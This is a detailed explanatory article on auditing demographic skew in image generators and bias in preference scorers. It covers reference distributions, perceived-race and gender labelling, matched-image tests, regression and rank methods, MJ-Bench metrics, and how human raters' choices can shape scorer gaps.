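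Gupta and Brown compared their images with equal shares and with US workforce statistics. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of women in the images and each reference.

| Images | Women shown | Compared with equal shares | Compared with US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, three older versions | 12–20% | 30–38 too few | 3–11 too many |
| Pilots, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2% | 48 too few | 7 too few |
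| Social workers, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 55% | 5 too many | 27 too few |
| Cleaners, all four versions | 8–20% | 30–42 too few | 26–38 too few |

Only 9% of US pilots are women, so the older versions showed slightly too many women by that standard and too few by the other. The pattern is reversed for social workers. The small differences, such as the 5 points for social workers, are within the margin of error.

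A workforce reference also depends on how the researcher matches the prompt to a job category. For cleaners, Gupta and Brown used 46% women, a weighted average of janitors (29%) and maids and housekeepers (89%). The share of women in the images is 9 to 21 percentage points below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids and housekeepers.

The choice of country also affects the measured skew. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared the output of five generators with German employment statistics. For German prompts about technical and engineering jobs, 66% of the faces were male, a clear skew compared with equal shares. But four of the five generators produced a smaller share of men than the German statistics for that sector.

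A census is a natural reference for race. The labeller classified 59.1% of people in Gupta and Brown's images as White, which is far above an equal share among six groups but close to the 57.8% of US residents who were White and not Hispanic in the 2020 census. However, the census counts Middle Eastern people as White, while the labeller put them in a separate group. Combining the two groups raises the images' figure to 68%, about 10 points above the census figure. Latino people made up 6.0% of the images and nearly 19% of the US population.

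Some prompts determine which demographics the images should show. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expects no demographic variation. For prompts that leave demographics open, OpenAI says there is no single correct balance, and it wants results to eventually reflect the user's location.

Users' expectations can also serve as the reference, but users disagree. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a service card for an image generator from Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of "basketball players". Some users would want a team whose members look alike, and others would want a particular mix. AWS therefore aims for diverse results without specifying a distribution. If researchers publish the raw shares for each prompt, readers can apply whichever reference they prefer.

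### Labelling perceived gender and race

People can label a few hundred images by hand, but large audits use software. The main approaches differ in the categories they allow and in how well they have been validated.

| Labeller | Used by | Categories | Evidence for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, a face classifier | Gupta and Brown | Man or woman; six racial groups | One author agreed on gender in 48 of 50 images |
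| FairFace, a face classifier | Klassert and colleagues | Male or female; White, Black, Asian, Indian | Accuracy in earlier research |
| Three vision-language models voting | Cai and colleagues | Man or woman; seven ethnic groups | Three annotators checked 400 videos |
| Similarity to photographs of real people | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Female or male; four racial groups | The people in the photographs stated their own race and gender |

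Gupta and Brown's check supports their broad finding that men dominate, but it used only 50 images, so the true agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. It also covers only gender, so their racial figures have no check of this kind.

Cai and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly. Three models, two of them from the Qwen family, labelled 16 frames of each video, and the team combined the models' answers by majority vote. The results correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. The models matched the human majority on 99.0% of videos for gender but only 83.3% for ethnicity. When the team kept only the videos where people and models agreed, the gender score rose from 0.846 to 0.863 and the diversity index from 0.745 to 0.761.

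These figures may not apply to other studies. The annotators were checking whether a video showed the attribute in its prompt, which is easier than labelling a person with no hint. A correlation also doesn't show which groups the models confuse. Mistaking Latino people for White people, for example, would undercount Latino people and overcount White people, and researchers need to know how often each error occurs to correct the counts.

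There is also a case against assigning these labels at all. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that race and gender are social categories that people identify with, and a synthetic person has no identity to report. Automatic labels can also suggest that appearance determines a person's race or gender. All four labellers in the table use only two genders, so they cannot count people who look non-binary.

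Abdel Magid and colleagues measure similarity instead. They compare each generated image with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender, and find which group it most resembles. The comparison uses an embedding space, where a model represents similar images as nearby points. Measuring similarity makes it clearer that the label describes appearance, but the result still depends on the model, which may have its own biases. Balestrio cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP applies the plain label "person" more readily to faces that are White or male.

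Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found the estimates too sensitive to light and shading. Balestrio adjusts each image's white balance using the background, selects areas of facial skin, and compares their colour with standard skin-tone scales. This should reduce the effect of lighting, though makeup and local redness can still affect the reading. Skin tone also leaves out hair texture and other features that viewers use to judge race, so it can't replace a measure of perceived race.

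Perceived labels are still useful for auditing skew, because viewers respond to how the people in the images look. Auditors should report the result in terms of perception, for example, "81% of the images show people the labeller perceived as men".

### What head counts miss

A set of images can have equal numbers of men and women and still be stereotyped. Suppose 100 hospital scenes show 50 men and 50 women. 40 of the men are doctors and 10 are nurses, while 10 of the women are doctors and 40 are nurses. The gender score, which is the share of men minus the share of women, is 0 overall but 0.6 among doctors and −0.6 among nurses.

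Cai and colleagues criticise earlier studies for counting identities without examining what the people are doing, which can hide a pattern of men in authority and women in supporting roles. They used prompts for 42 activities, such as baking, fishing and praying, and calculated the gender score for each. The scores show which activities a generator associates with men or women, but not whether, within a single picture, the man is giving instructions while the woman takes notes.

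Posture, clothing and setting need separate labels. Abdel Magid and colleagues measure exposed skin by dividing an image into body skin, face, hair and clothing, then calculating what share of the visible person is bare skin, not counting the face. Researchers can compare that share between men and women under the same prompt. *GLEaN* (2026), which presents bias to the public, tabulates emotion as well as gender, skin tone and age. It also blends more than 1,000 faces from each prompt into one portrait. The portrait is easy to understand, but it can't show how much the individual faces vary.

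Variety within a group also matters, because a generator could show every group equally often and still depict one of them as a single repeated type. Balestrio cites Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that Stable Diffusion sexualised women from non-Western regions and made them look alike.

A researcher can measure such patterns by listing the roles, poses and settings of interest, having people label the images for them, and comparing the results across groups. The images must show enough for these differences to be visible. Many audits request close-up portraits because they are easy to classify, but these show little about a person's role.

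### Asking people which generator is less biased

Klassert and colleagues also collected human votes through a website, BAFIS, which showed visitors an occupation prompt and up to four images from each of two anonymous generators. Visitors voted separately on bias, image quality and match to the prompt, and could choose a tie or mark both generators as bad. In one month the site collected 459 comparisons, 251 in English and 208 in German.

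The table shows the combined ratings on an Elo scale. Higher ratings are better, and a generator with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

| Generator | Bias | Image quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1114 | 868 | 1021 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1024 | 1042 | 974 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1010 | 971 | 1028 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 952 | 1176 | 1004 |
| Playground v2.5 | 900 | 943 | 973 |

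DALL-E 3 ranked as the least biased model but last on quality, while FLUX.1-dev ranked first on quality and fourth on bias. Based on these ratings, FLUX.1-dev should beat DALL-E 3 about 85% of the time on quality and lose to it about 72% of the time on bias. A preference scorer trained on the quality votes would learn to favour FLUX.1-dev, even though the same visitors considered it more biased. Klassert and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev did well because of its photorealistic images, and the ratings don't show that diversity lowers quality.

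The ranking for prompt match differs from the other two. The ratings are also much closer together, and the 55 points between first and last could easily be noise. DALL-E 3 ranked last in English and first in German. Klassert and colleagues attribute its German result to a feature that automatically rewrites prompts and translates them into English.

The votes on bias partly agree with counts of the faces. For English prompts, the share of White faces was 43% for DALL-E 3, 68% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 70% for Midjourney, 87% for FLUX.1-dev and 91% for Playground. FLUX.1-dev and Playground had the lowest ratings for bias. FLUX.1-dev showed nearly equal numbers of men and women for the simplest English prompts, so its low rating may mean that visitors paid more attention to race than to gender, though five generators are too few to be sure.

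Small samples limit both methods. A perfectly balanced generator will show only one gender in about one of every eight sets of four images, and a visitor could reasonably take that for bias. For their own gender measure, Klassert and colleagues averaged each generator's distance from an equal split, where 0 is balanced and 0.5 means only one gender. DALL-E 3 scored best, at 0.195. If they calculated this from the four images for each prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.19 by chance, so DALL-E 3's score would be no evidence of skew.

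BAFIS defines bias in relation to "existing societal expectations", so each visitor judged the images against their own idea of those expectations. Because the site collected no personal information, the votes can't show whether judgments differed by gender or ethnicity.

### What developers publish and audits find

Developers often describe a model's tests and limits in a system card or model card. The most detailed recent figures on who appears in the images come from OpenAI's 2025 system card addendum, which compares GPT-4o's image generator with the older DALL-E 3. These are the results for prompts that ask for one person, such as "a doctor".

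| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts showing more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Entropy measures how evenly the images are divided by gender, with 0 for a single gender and 1 for an equal split. GPT-4o did better on every measure, but for 54% of the prompts, all 20 images still showed the same gender. The overall split of 79% men to 21% women would have an entropy of about 0.74. The reported entropy is much lower, at 0.27, which suggests that OpenAI calculated it for each prompt and that the images for most prompts lean heavily towards one gender.

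The share of prompts whose images show more than one gender is a weak test, because a prompt passes with only one woman among 20 people. If a generator showed women only 5% of the time, 64% of prompts would still pass.

OpenAI's later cards, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), cover content policy violations but have no figures on who appears in the images.

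Google has published less on this subject. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialist teams evaluated representation but gives no results. The *Veo 3 Model Card*, for Google's video generator, reports a skew towards lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race, but doesn't quantify it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives human preference ratings with margins of error but no demographic figures.

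AWS reported that Nova Canvas showed women 52% of the time and men 48% in a test on retail products. In a second test, the gender disparity was below 5% for all 14 occupations, though AWS doesn't explain how it labelled the faces. One of the occupations was social worker, where an almost equal split would leave women about 30 points below their share of US social workers. AWS used ImageReward to test image quality and reported these demographic counts separately.

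Independent audits find larger skews. Gupta and Brown found 77.0% men in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in 3 Medium, so newer versions weren't consistently more balanced. Even for ten occupations historically associated with women, 57.6% of images showed men.

Balestrio tested the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. More than 96% of the people in both generators' images were White. Gemini mostly showed women and GPT mostly showed men, so pooling the two would have hidden much of the gender skew.

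OpenAI measured GPT-4o's output as 67% White, far below Balestrio's result for the later GPT Image 1.5. This doesn't show that the newer model is more skewed, because OpenAI's prompts included occupations and descriptions such as "a happy person", while Balestrio's asked only for a person. Testing whether the skew changed would require running the same prompts through both models and labeling the images in the same way.

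## Testing a scorer for demographic bias with matched images

To find out whether a preference scorer favours some groups, a researcher has to compare its scores for pictures of people from different groups. The pictures should form a matched image set, in which the people differ in perceived race, gender or age and everything else is as similar as possible. The score gap is the difference in average score between two groups under the same prompt. Counting the people from each group in a generator's images doesn't test the scorer, because it measures only the generator.

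### Making and scoring the images

Researchers can generate matched images from prompts that differ only in the demographic words, such as "an East Asian man" and "an East Asian woman" baking in the same kitchen, but the generator may also change the pose, lighting or clothes. Editing a single picture keeps more of the scene, though the edit can leave visible marks. Adjusting the pixels directly, for example by lightening the skin, leaves the face and background in place but tests only skin tone.

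The scoring prompt should omit the attribute under test. A picture of a man deserves a lower score for "a photo of a female doctor" because it doesn't match the prompt, but pictures of a man and a woman match "a photo of a doctor" equally well. Using one prompt for the whole set also cancels the arbitrary offset that each prompt adds to a preference score.

Scorers use different scales, so a gap of 0.1 may be large for one and tiny for another. Researchers therefore standardise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation. The size of the gap still depends on which scores they use to calculate the standard deviation. If they pool many prompts, differences between prompts increase the standard deviation, and the gap under any one prompt looks smaller.

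### Estimating the gap

Abdel Magid and colleagues fit a regression for each combination of scorer, dataset and prompt:

score = β0 + β1 × race + β2 × gender + β3 × (race × gender) + error

Suppose these are the average standardised scores for "a photo of a doctor":

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Black | 0.0 | −0.6 |

With White men as the reference group, β0 is 0.4. The race coefficient β1 is −0.4, the gap between Black and White men. The gender coefficient β2 is −0.2, the gap between White women and White men. Adding these together predicts a score of −0.2 for Black women, but their average is −0.6. The interaction β3 is the difference, −0.4, which an audit that tested race and gender separately would miss.

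In this example, β2 measures the gender gap only among White people. Averaged over both races, women score 0.4 below men, which is twice that gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues define β2 as the average for women minus the average for men, which requires coding the groups around their overall average. Anyone repeating the analysis needs to check the coding, and also the sign, since some researchers subtract women's scores from men's.

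The second method ranks the images in each matched set from highest score (rank 1) to lowest, then averages the ranks for each group. In the example, images of White people average 1.5 and images of Black people 3.5, while a scorer with no preference would give both about 2.5. Ranks pick up even a small preference if it is consistent, but they don't measure its size, so the averages would be the same if every score in the table were ten times smaller.

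Detecting small gaps takes many images. With 100 separate images of men and 100 of women, the 95% margin of error for one prompt's gap is about 0.28 standard deviations. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 770 images of each. Comparing images within matched sets reduces the number needed, because differences between scenes cancel out.

Audits also run many tests at once. Abdel Magid and colleagues count a coefficient as significant at p < 0.05. If there were no real gaps, about one in 20 coefficients would still reach that level by chance. Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

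### Race rankings

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied both methods to PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP, using three existing sets of matched images. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and environments.

They combined these images with four sets of prompts. Two sets come from psychological theories of how people stereotype groups. The Stereotype Content Model covers warmth and competence, with prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person". The ABC model covers agency, beliefs and communion, with words such as "powerful", "conservative" and "dishonest". The third set uses descriptors from an earlier audit of image generators, and the fourth uses occupations.

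HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest across datasets and prompts. They also scored White men above White women. The order stayed the same for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so these scorers were not simply linking White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which measures whether an image matches its prompt, ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last. Differences between groups were smaller for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore than for HPS and ImageReward.

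The matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds, which could also affect the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge these differences, but reply that perfect demographic counterfactuals don't exist in the real world either, and that the disparities appear across several datasets. This only partly answers the objection, because all three datasets are synthetic and could share the same error if image generators tend to draw White faces with fewer defects. Attractiveness is another possible confounder, since *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores correlate with it.

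The objection is strongest against the HPS and ImageReward rankings, which kept the same order for every prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in preference for White people, but a fixed difference in image quality would also produce it. Such a difference could not easily explain VQAScore's results, because the order reversed while the images stayed the same.

Some evidence for a built-in preference doesn't depend on the matched sets. When Abdel Magid and colleagues used HPS and ImageReward to optimise images, most of the people in the images who had not looked White before looked White afterwards.

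### Changing only skin lightness

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested how much the choice of images can distort an audit. Xu took 54 synthetic images and 210 real photographs of faces, lightened and darkened only the skin in steps, and scored all seven versions of each picture with the prompt "a photo".

The table shows how far each scorer favoured darker or lighter versions. Each row uses that scorer's own scale.

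| Scorer | Synthetic faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.211 towards darker | 0.032 towards lighter |
| PickScore | 0.051 towards darker (not significant) | 0.008 towards darker (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | 0.0027 towards darker | 0.0022 towards lighter |
| ImageReward | 0.014 towards lighter (not significant) | 0.016 towards lighter (not significant) |

The aesthetic predictor scored darker skin clearly higher on synthetic faces, but on real photographs it scored lighter skin higher, by a much smaller margin. An audit using only synthetic faces would have missed this reversal. Xu attributes the synthetic result mainly to other features that the generator changes along with skin tone.

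On real faces, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores to pictures close to the original, and lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. To check whether skin was the reason, Xu made the same lightness changes to everything except the skin, and the scores fell by about as much. These two scorers were therefore responding largely to the editing itself, which an auditor comparing edited faces with untouched ones could mistake for bias. Comparing two edited versions avoids the problem, as long as the edits are equally strong.

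Xu also stretched and narrowed people's bodies in the images. Scores fell as the distortion increased (correlation −0.40) but had almost no correlation with body width. These edits can't measure a preference about body shape because they also change the quality of the picture.

Xu's conclusion that HPSv2 is practically insensitive to skin lightness is doubtful, because it relies on the numbers being small when the scores are not standardised. HPSv2's raw scores are themselves small fractions, and 0.0022 would be 0.22 on the scale of its published benchmark. Xu also found that choosing the best of four images with HPSv2 noticeably changed the average skin tone, so the effect is not negligible compared with other differences in HPSv2's scores.

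These results show that agreement among synthetic datasets is weak evidence about how a scorer treats photographs of real people. They do not refute the race rankings, as Xu points out. The test varied skin lightness but did not change hair or facial features, and it used only one neutral prompt.

### Gender and occupation

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scorers generally gave higher scores to images of men for jobs that mostly men do in the US, and to images of women for jobs that mostly women do. The largest gaps reported in their supplement included nurse and receptionist, where women scored higher, and handyman, where men did.

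On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the prompts named occupations. If four in five did, we would expect 24 of the 30 to name occupations by chance.

The occupational gaps were strongest in CausalFace and weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or workplace can help show the person's job. When the picture shows only a face, gender may be one of the few features a scorer can connect with the word "nurse". Some of the largest gender gaps in SocialCounterfactuals came instead from words such as "meek", "poor", "thug" and "seductive".

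The gap can do harm even if it reflects the scorers' training data. Scorers reward images that fit the prompt, and if most nurses in their training data were women, that may well explain why they score a picture of a woman higher for "nurse". But a picture of a male nurse fully satisfies the same prompt. If a developer uses the scorer to choose the best picture, it will favor women over men even though the user never mentioned gender.

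Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that the scorers reward conformity to the dominant group as well as quality. They also found that the scorers favoured men in a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, but didn't favour women in occupations where most workers are men, so employment figures don't fully explain the preference. The scorers could prefer men in general, or the pictures of men could be better.

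A neutral prompt can help separate an occupational stereotype from a fixed difference between the images:

occupational effect = gap under "a photo of a nurse" − gap under "a photo of a person"

Suppose a scorer rates images of women 0.3 higher than matched images of men for the prompt "nurse", but 0.2 lower for the neutral prompt "person". Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an occupational effect of 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5 in favour of women. If the men's images are sharper, this should raise their scores by a similar amount under both prompts, so the subtraction largely removes it. We can't tell from this calculation whether the 0.2 gap for "person" comes from bias or image quality.

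Prompts such as "a photo of an altruistic person" may also be unlike anything in the scorers' training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues accept this possibility, but point to consistent results across models and datasets. However, PickScore and HPS both build on CLIP, so their results may agree because they inherited the same associations from it. The results can't show that the people who compared the training images held these biases, though they still matter to users, who can type any prompt they like. Repeating the test with real users' prompts about people would help.

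### A second audit with different results

Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, PickScore and two versions of HPS on images from the generator FLUX. For each of 42 activities, they generated images of people from seven ethnic groups, with 100 images per prompt. Three people checked a random sample of 100 images, and a majority agreed that 97 of them showed the intended attributes.

To measure gender gaps, Cai and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "an East Asian woman is baking", then scored them against the prompt "an East Asian person is baking". Each prompt also described the setting. They subtracted women's average standardised score from men's, so a positive gap favours men.

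For ethnicity, they used images of "an East Asian person" and scored them against "a person is baking". They then converted the groups' scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With seven groups, equal scores would give each a share of 14.3%.

HPSv2.0's shares ranged only from 10.1% for White people to 17.4% for Middle Eastern people. This looks close to even, and the diversity index was 0.849 out of a possible 0.857. But softmax makes sizeable gaps look small. The original gap can be recovered from the logarithm of the ratio between two shares:

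gap = ln(0.174 / 0.101) ≈ 0.55

That is almost as large as HPSv2.0's gender gap. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for each scorer, which are approximate because the published shares are averages over 42 activities.

| Scorer | Gender gap (men minus women) | Highest-scoring ethnic group | Lowest-scoring ethnic group | Approximate gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
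| CLIP | −0.07 | White | Indian | 0.35 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | Middle Eastern | White | 0.55 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | Latino | Black | 0.49 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | East Asian | Indian | 0.52 |

HPSv2.0 has a large gender gap. If scores follow a bell curve and the standard deviation reflects variation among similar images, a randomly chosen picture of a man would score higher than one of a woman about two times in three. With HPSv2.1 and PickScore, the picture of the woman would score higher about 53% of the time.

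PickScore and HPSv2.1 also differ very little from CLIP, and Cai and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. The two scorers' slight preference for women may therefore come from CLIP rather than from training on human choices. HPSv2.0, however, moved 0.68 towards men.

The averages hide some variation between ethnic groups. PickScore favoured Indian men over Indian women by 0.15, but Latina women over Latino men by 0.35. HPSv2.0 favoured men in every group, by between 0.48 and 0.73.

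### Why the audits disagree on race

The two audits give nearly opposite results for White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 ranked them last of seven groups and HPSv2.1 ranked them sixth.

The version of HPS is one possible reason. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite the HPSv2 paper but don't specify version 2.0 or 2.1. The gender gap changed from +0.60 to −0.10 between versions. But neither version ranked White people first in Cai and colleagues' test, so the version can't be the whole explanation.

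The statistics can't explain the reversal either. Ranks exaggerate small differences and softmax understates large ones, but neither should move a group from first place to last.

The remaining difference is in the images and prompts. Cai and colleagues used FLUX scenes of people doing things, with prompts that describe the setting in detail. Abdel Magid and colleagues used older image sets, including plain faces, with short prompts about traits and jobs. A description of a warm kitchen gives a scorer much more to match than "a photo of an honest person" does. The generators may also differ in which groups they render well.

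Gender may also have affected Cai and colleagues' ethnicity results, because their prompts for those images didn't specify it. Suppose FLUX drew men in 90% of the images of Middle Eastern people but only 50% of those of White people. HPSv2.0's preference for men would then create a gap of 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 between the groups, even if ethnicity had no effect on its scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues avoid this problem by including both race and gender in the regression.

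Scoring both image collections with both versions of HPS, using the same prompts, would show which of these causes matters most. Until then, neither ranking of racial groups should be treated as a fixed property of HPS. The evidence that HPSv2.0 favours men is stronger, because it did so in all seven ethnic groups and by a much larger margin than CLIP did.

### Bias measures in MJ-Bench

MJ-Bench, which also tests scorers on safer and less safe images, summarizes bias in three numbers. Chen and colleagues edited pictures of people to vary their age, race and gender. In the occupation pictures, they also varied nationality and religion. The images cover 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. A vision-language judge rates how likely the person is to have the occupation, and an unbiased judge should give every version the same rating.

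Few US pilots are women, so a judge that tried to estimate accurately the probability the question asks for would give women lower ratings. MJ-Bench would count this as bias, although the judge was answering the question. Asking how well the image shows a pilot would better test whether the judge treats the two pictures equally.

The first measure, accuracy, is the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a chosen threshold. The other two are:

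Gini-based equality score = 1 − (sum of |si − sj| over all i and j) / (2n² × mean)

normalised dispersion score = 1 − (standard deviation / mean)

Here si is the score of image i, and n is the number of images. All three measures reach 100% when every score is the same, so a judge that gives every picture 5 out of 10 would look perfectly fair despite being useless.

The second and third measures divide by the mean, so they depend on where the scale starts. For scores of 1 and 2, the sum of differences is 2, because the calculation counts the pair in both directions. The Gini-based score is 1 − 2/(2 × 4 × 1.5) = 0.83. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the difference between the images, but it raises the Gini-based score to 1 − 2/(2 × 4 × 11.5) = 0.98 and the dispersion score from 0.67 to 0.96.

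Pairwise training doesn't determine this constant, so a preference scorer can look more or less fair for no meaningful reason. Negative scores can also push the Gini-based score above its supposed maximum. For example, scores of −1 and −2 give 1.17. Adding a constant doesn't change accuracy, but multiplying every score by 10 lowers accuracy because it pushes more pairs over the threshold.

These are some of the results from the 2024 release, in per cent:

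| Judge or scorer | Accuracy | Gini-based score | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 83.7 | 88.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 92.8 | 82.5 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 61.4 | 92.1 | 85.7 |
| CLIP score | 57.4 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0 | 87.6 | 77.9 |
| ImageReward | 40.9 | 85.3 | 73.7 |
| PickScore | 31.0 | 81.1 | 66.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 had the highest accuracy of the models tested. But when Chen and colleagues used it to judge which of two images better matched a prompt, it scored more than half of the pairs as ties and got only 50.8% of the rest right, about the same as guessing. Its apparent fairness may just mean that it is poor at distinguishing images. PickScore had the lowest accuracy, but it also tends to give images widely different scores on other tasks, so its low accuracy could reflect that tendency as much as any bias.

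The measures also count random variation as bias. If a scorer favours the man in half the pairs and the woman in the other half by the same amount, its average score gap is zero, but its accuracy can still be low. The three numbers don't show which group benefits.

People also ranked Chen and colleagues' six generators, each tuned with a different judge, for bias. The versions tuned with GPT-4o and HPSv2.1 did best. GPT-4 Vision was the most accurate judge, but its version came fourth. Across the six, the rank correlation with people's judgments works out to 0.14 for accuracy, 0.54 for the Gini-based score and 0.83 for the dispersion score. The dispersion score's result is encouraging, but six judges are too few to establish that the measure works, and the score still depends on an arbitrary constant.

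The signed, standardised score gap is more useful, because it gives direction and size and doesn't change when every score shifts by a constant. Researchers should report it alongside the scorer's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, so that readers don't mistake a scorer that fails to distinguish between images for an unbiased one.

### Auditing a scorer on existing images

Developers often use the LAION aesthetic predictor to choose training images, so it also matters which real pictures it keeps. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1.2 billion captioned images that the predictor had scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality.

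For each identity term, they calculated pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the term appears above the cut-off and how often chance would predict. A positive value means the filter keeps more of those images than expected. "Woman" and "women" had the highest values of all the terms tested. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims appeared less often than expected, while terms for Christians, Hindus and Buddhists appeared more often.

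The counts matter as well as the ratios. "White" and the terms for Latino people both had a value of −0.95, but the first appeared in 9,617 captions above the cut-off and the second in only 26. No caption above the cut-off contained "non-binary".

Captions often mention race only when the subject isn't White, so these counts miss many pictures of White people. The images also aren't matched. Pictures captioned "woman" may include more professional portraits, for example, which could score well because of their lighting. Taylor and colleagues therefore show how the filter changes a dataset, but not that the predictor would score a woman higher than a man in an otherwise identical picture. The filter's effect still matters to anyone training a generator on the filtered data, whatever its cause.

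Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, nearly all of them paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a Western bias, but the type of object probably explains part of it, since no Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did.

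The predictor's preference for realistic pictures is clearer among paintings. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography competition website. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings.

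## How raters' preferences and attractive faces enter the scores

A score gap between matched images has several possible causes. The people who rated the training images may have preferred one group, or their instructions may have encouraged that preference. One group may have appeared more often in the better-made images. The backbone may have linked certain people with certain words before it was trained on any ratings. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiring a wider range of raters, for example, won't fix a gap that comes from the backbone.

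Cai and colleagues showed that raters' choices alone can create a gap between men's and women's scores. For each activity and ethnic group, they paired each of 100 FLUX images of men with each of 100 images of women, which gave 2.94 million pairs in total. They labelled the man as the winner of every pair in one training set and the woman in the other, then added 537,660 ordinary pairs to each set. The scorer trained on the first set rated men 1.53 standard deviations above women, while the scorer trained on the second rated women 0.74 standard deviations above men. Both scorers started from CLIP, which had almost no gap.

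This experiment is an extreme case, because about 85% of the training pairs favoured the same gender. Cai and colleagues also appear to have tested the scorers on images from the training pairs. The experiment shows that a scorer can learn a gender preference from choices, but not that real raters' choices contain one.

### Choices between men and women

To look for such a preference, Cai and colleagues examined HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. They used a language model to read the captions and three vision-language models to label the people in the images. They kept the pairs that showed one of the study's 42 activities, 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. Among pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other, they checked whether raters chose the man or the woman more often for each activity.

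In HPDv2, raters favoured men for 18 of the 26 verbs that had suitable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women for 11 of 18. If a coin toss decided which gender was favoured for each verb, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about 48% of the time. The HPDv2 result is therefore suggestive, but the Pick-a-Pic result could easily be chance. The counts also ignore the size of the preference, since a verb for which men won 51% of pairs counts as much as one for which they won 90%.

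HPSv2.0 favours men and PickScore slightly favours women, which matches the direction of the gaps in their training data. Cai and colleagues conclude that the scorers learned these preferences from the data. This is plausible for HPSv2.0, but PickScore's gap is too close to CLIP's to support the claim. HPSv2.1's training data is unreleased, so nobody outside its team can check that scorer in the same way.

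Even a clear majority for one gender doesn't prove that raters cared about gender. Suppose generator A makes better images than generator B, and raters always choose A. If A draws women 70% of the time and B draws them 40% of the time, then:

A's woman against B's man: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of all pairs

A's man against B's woman: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of all pairs

Raters preferred the image of a woman in 78% (0.42/0.54) of the man-woman pairs, although they looked only at quality. A scorer trained on these choices could learn to give images of women higher scores.

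Something similar could have happened in both datasets. Each HPDv2 pair compares images from different sources. Kirstain and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. But Pick-a-Pic also contains pairs of images from the same generator, and repeating the gender analysis on those pairs would remove most of this problem.

### Whether raters preferred White people

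Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who made up 43.3% of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic. But these figures show a preference only if White people made up a smaller share of the rejected images, and the paper's table doesn't include that share.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs and 430 of the chosen images show a White person. The meaning of that number depends on the images they turned down:

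| Rejected images showing a White person | How often raters chose an image of a White person when they saw one | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 59% | Raters favoured these images |
| 430 | 50% | No preference |
| 550 | 44% | Raters favoured other images |

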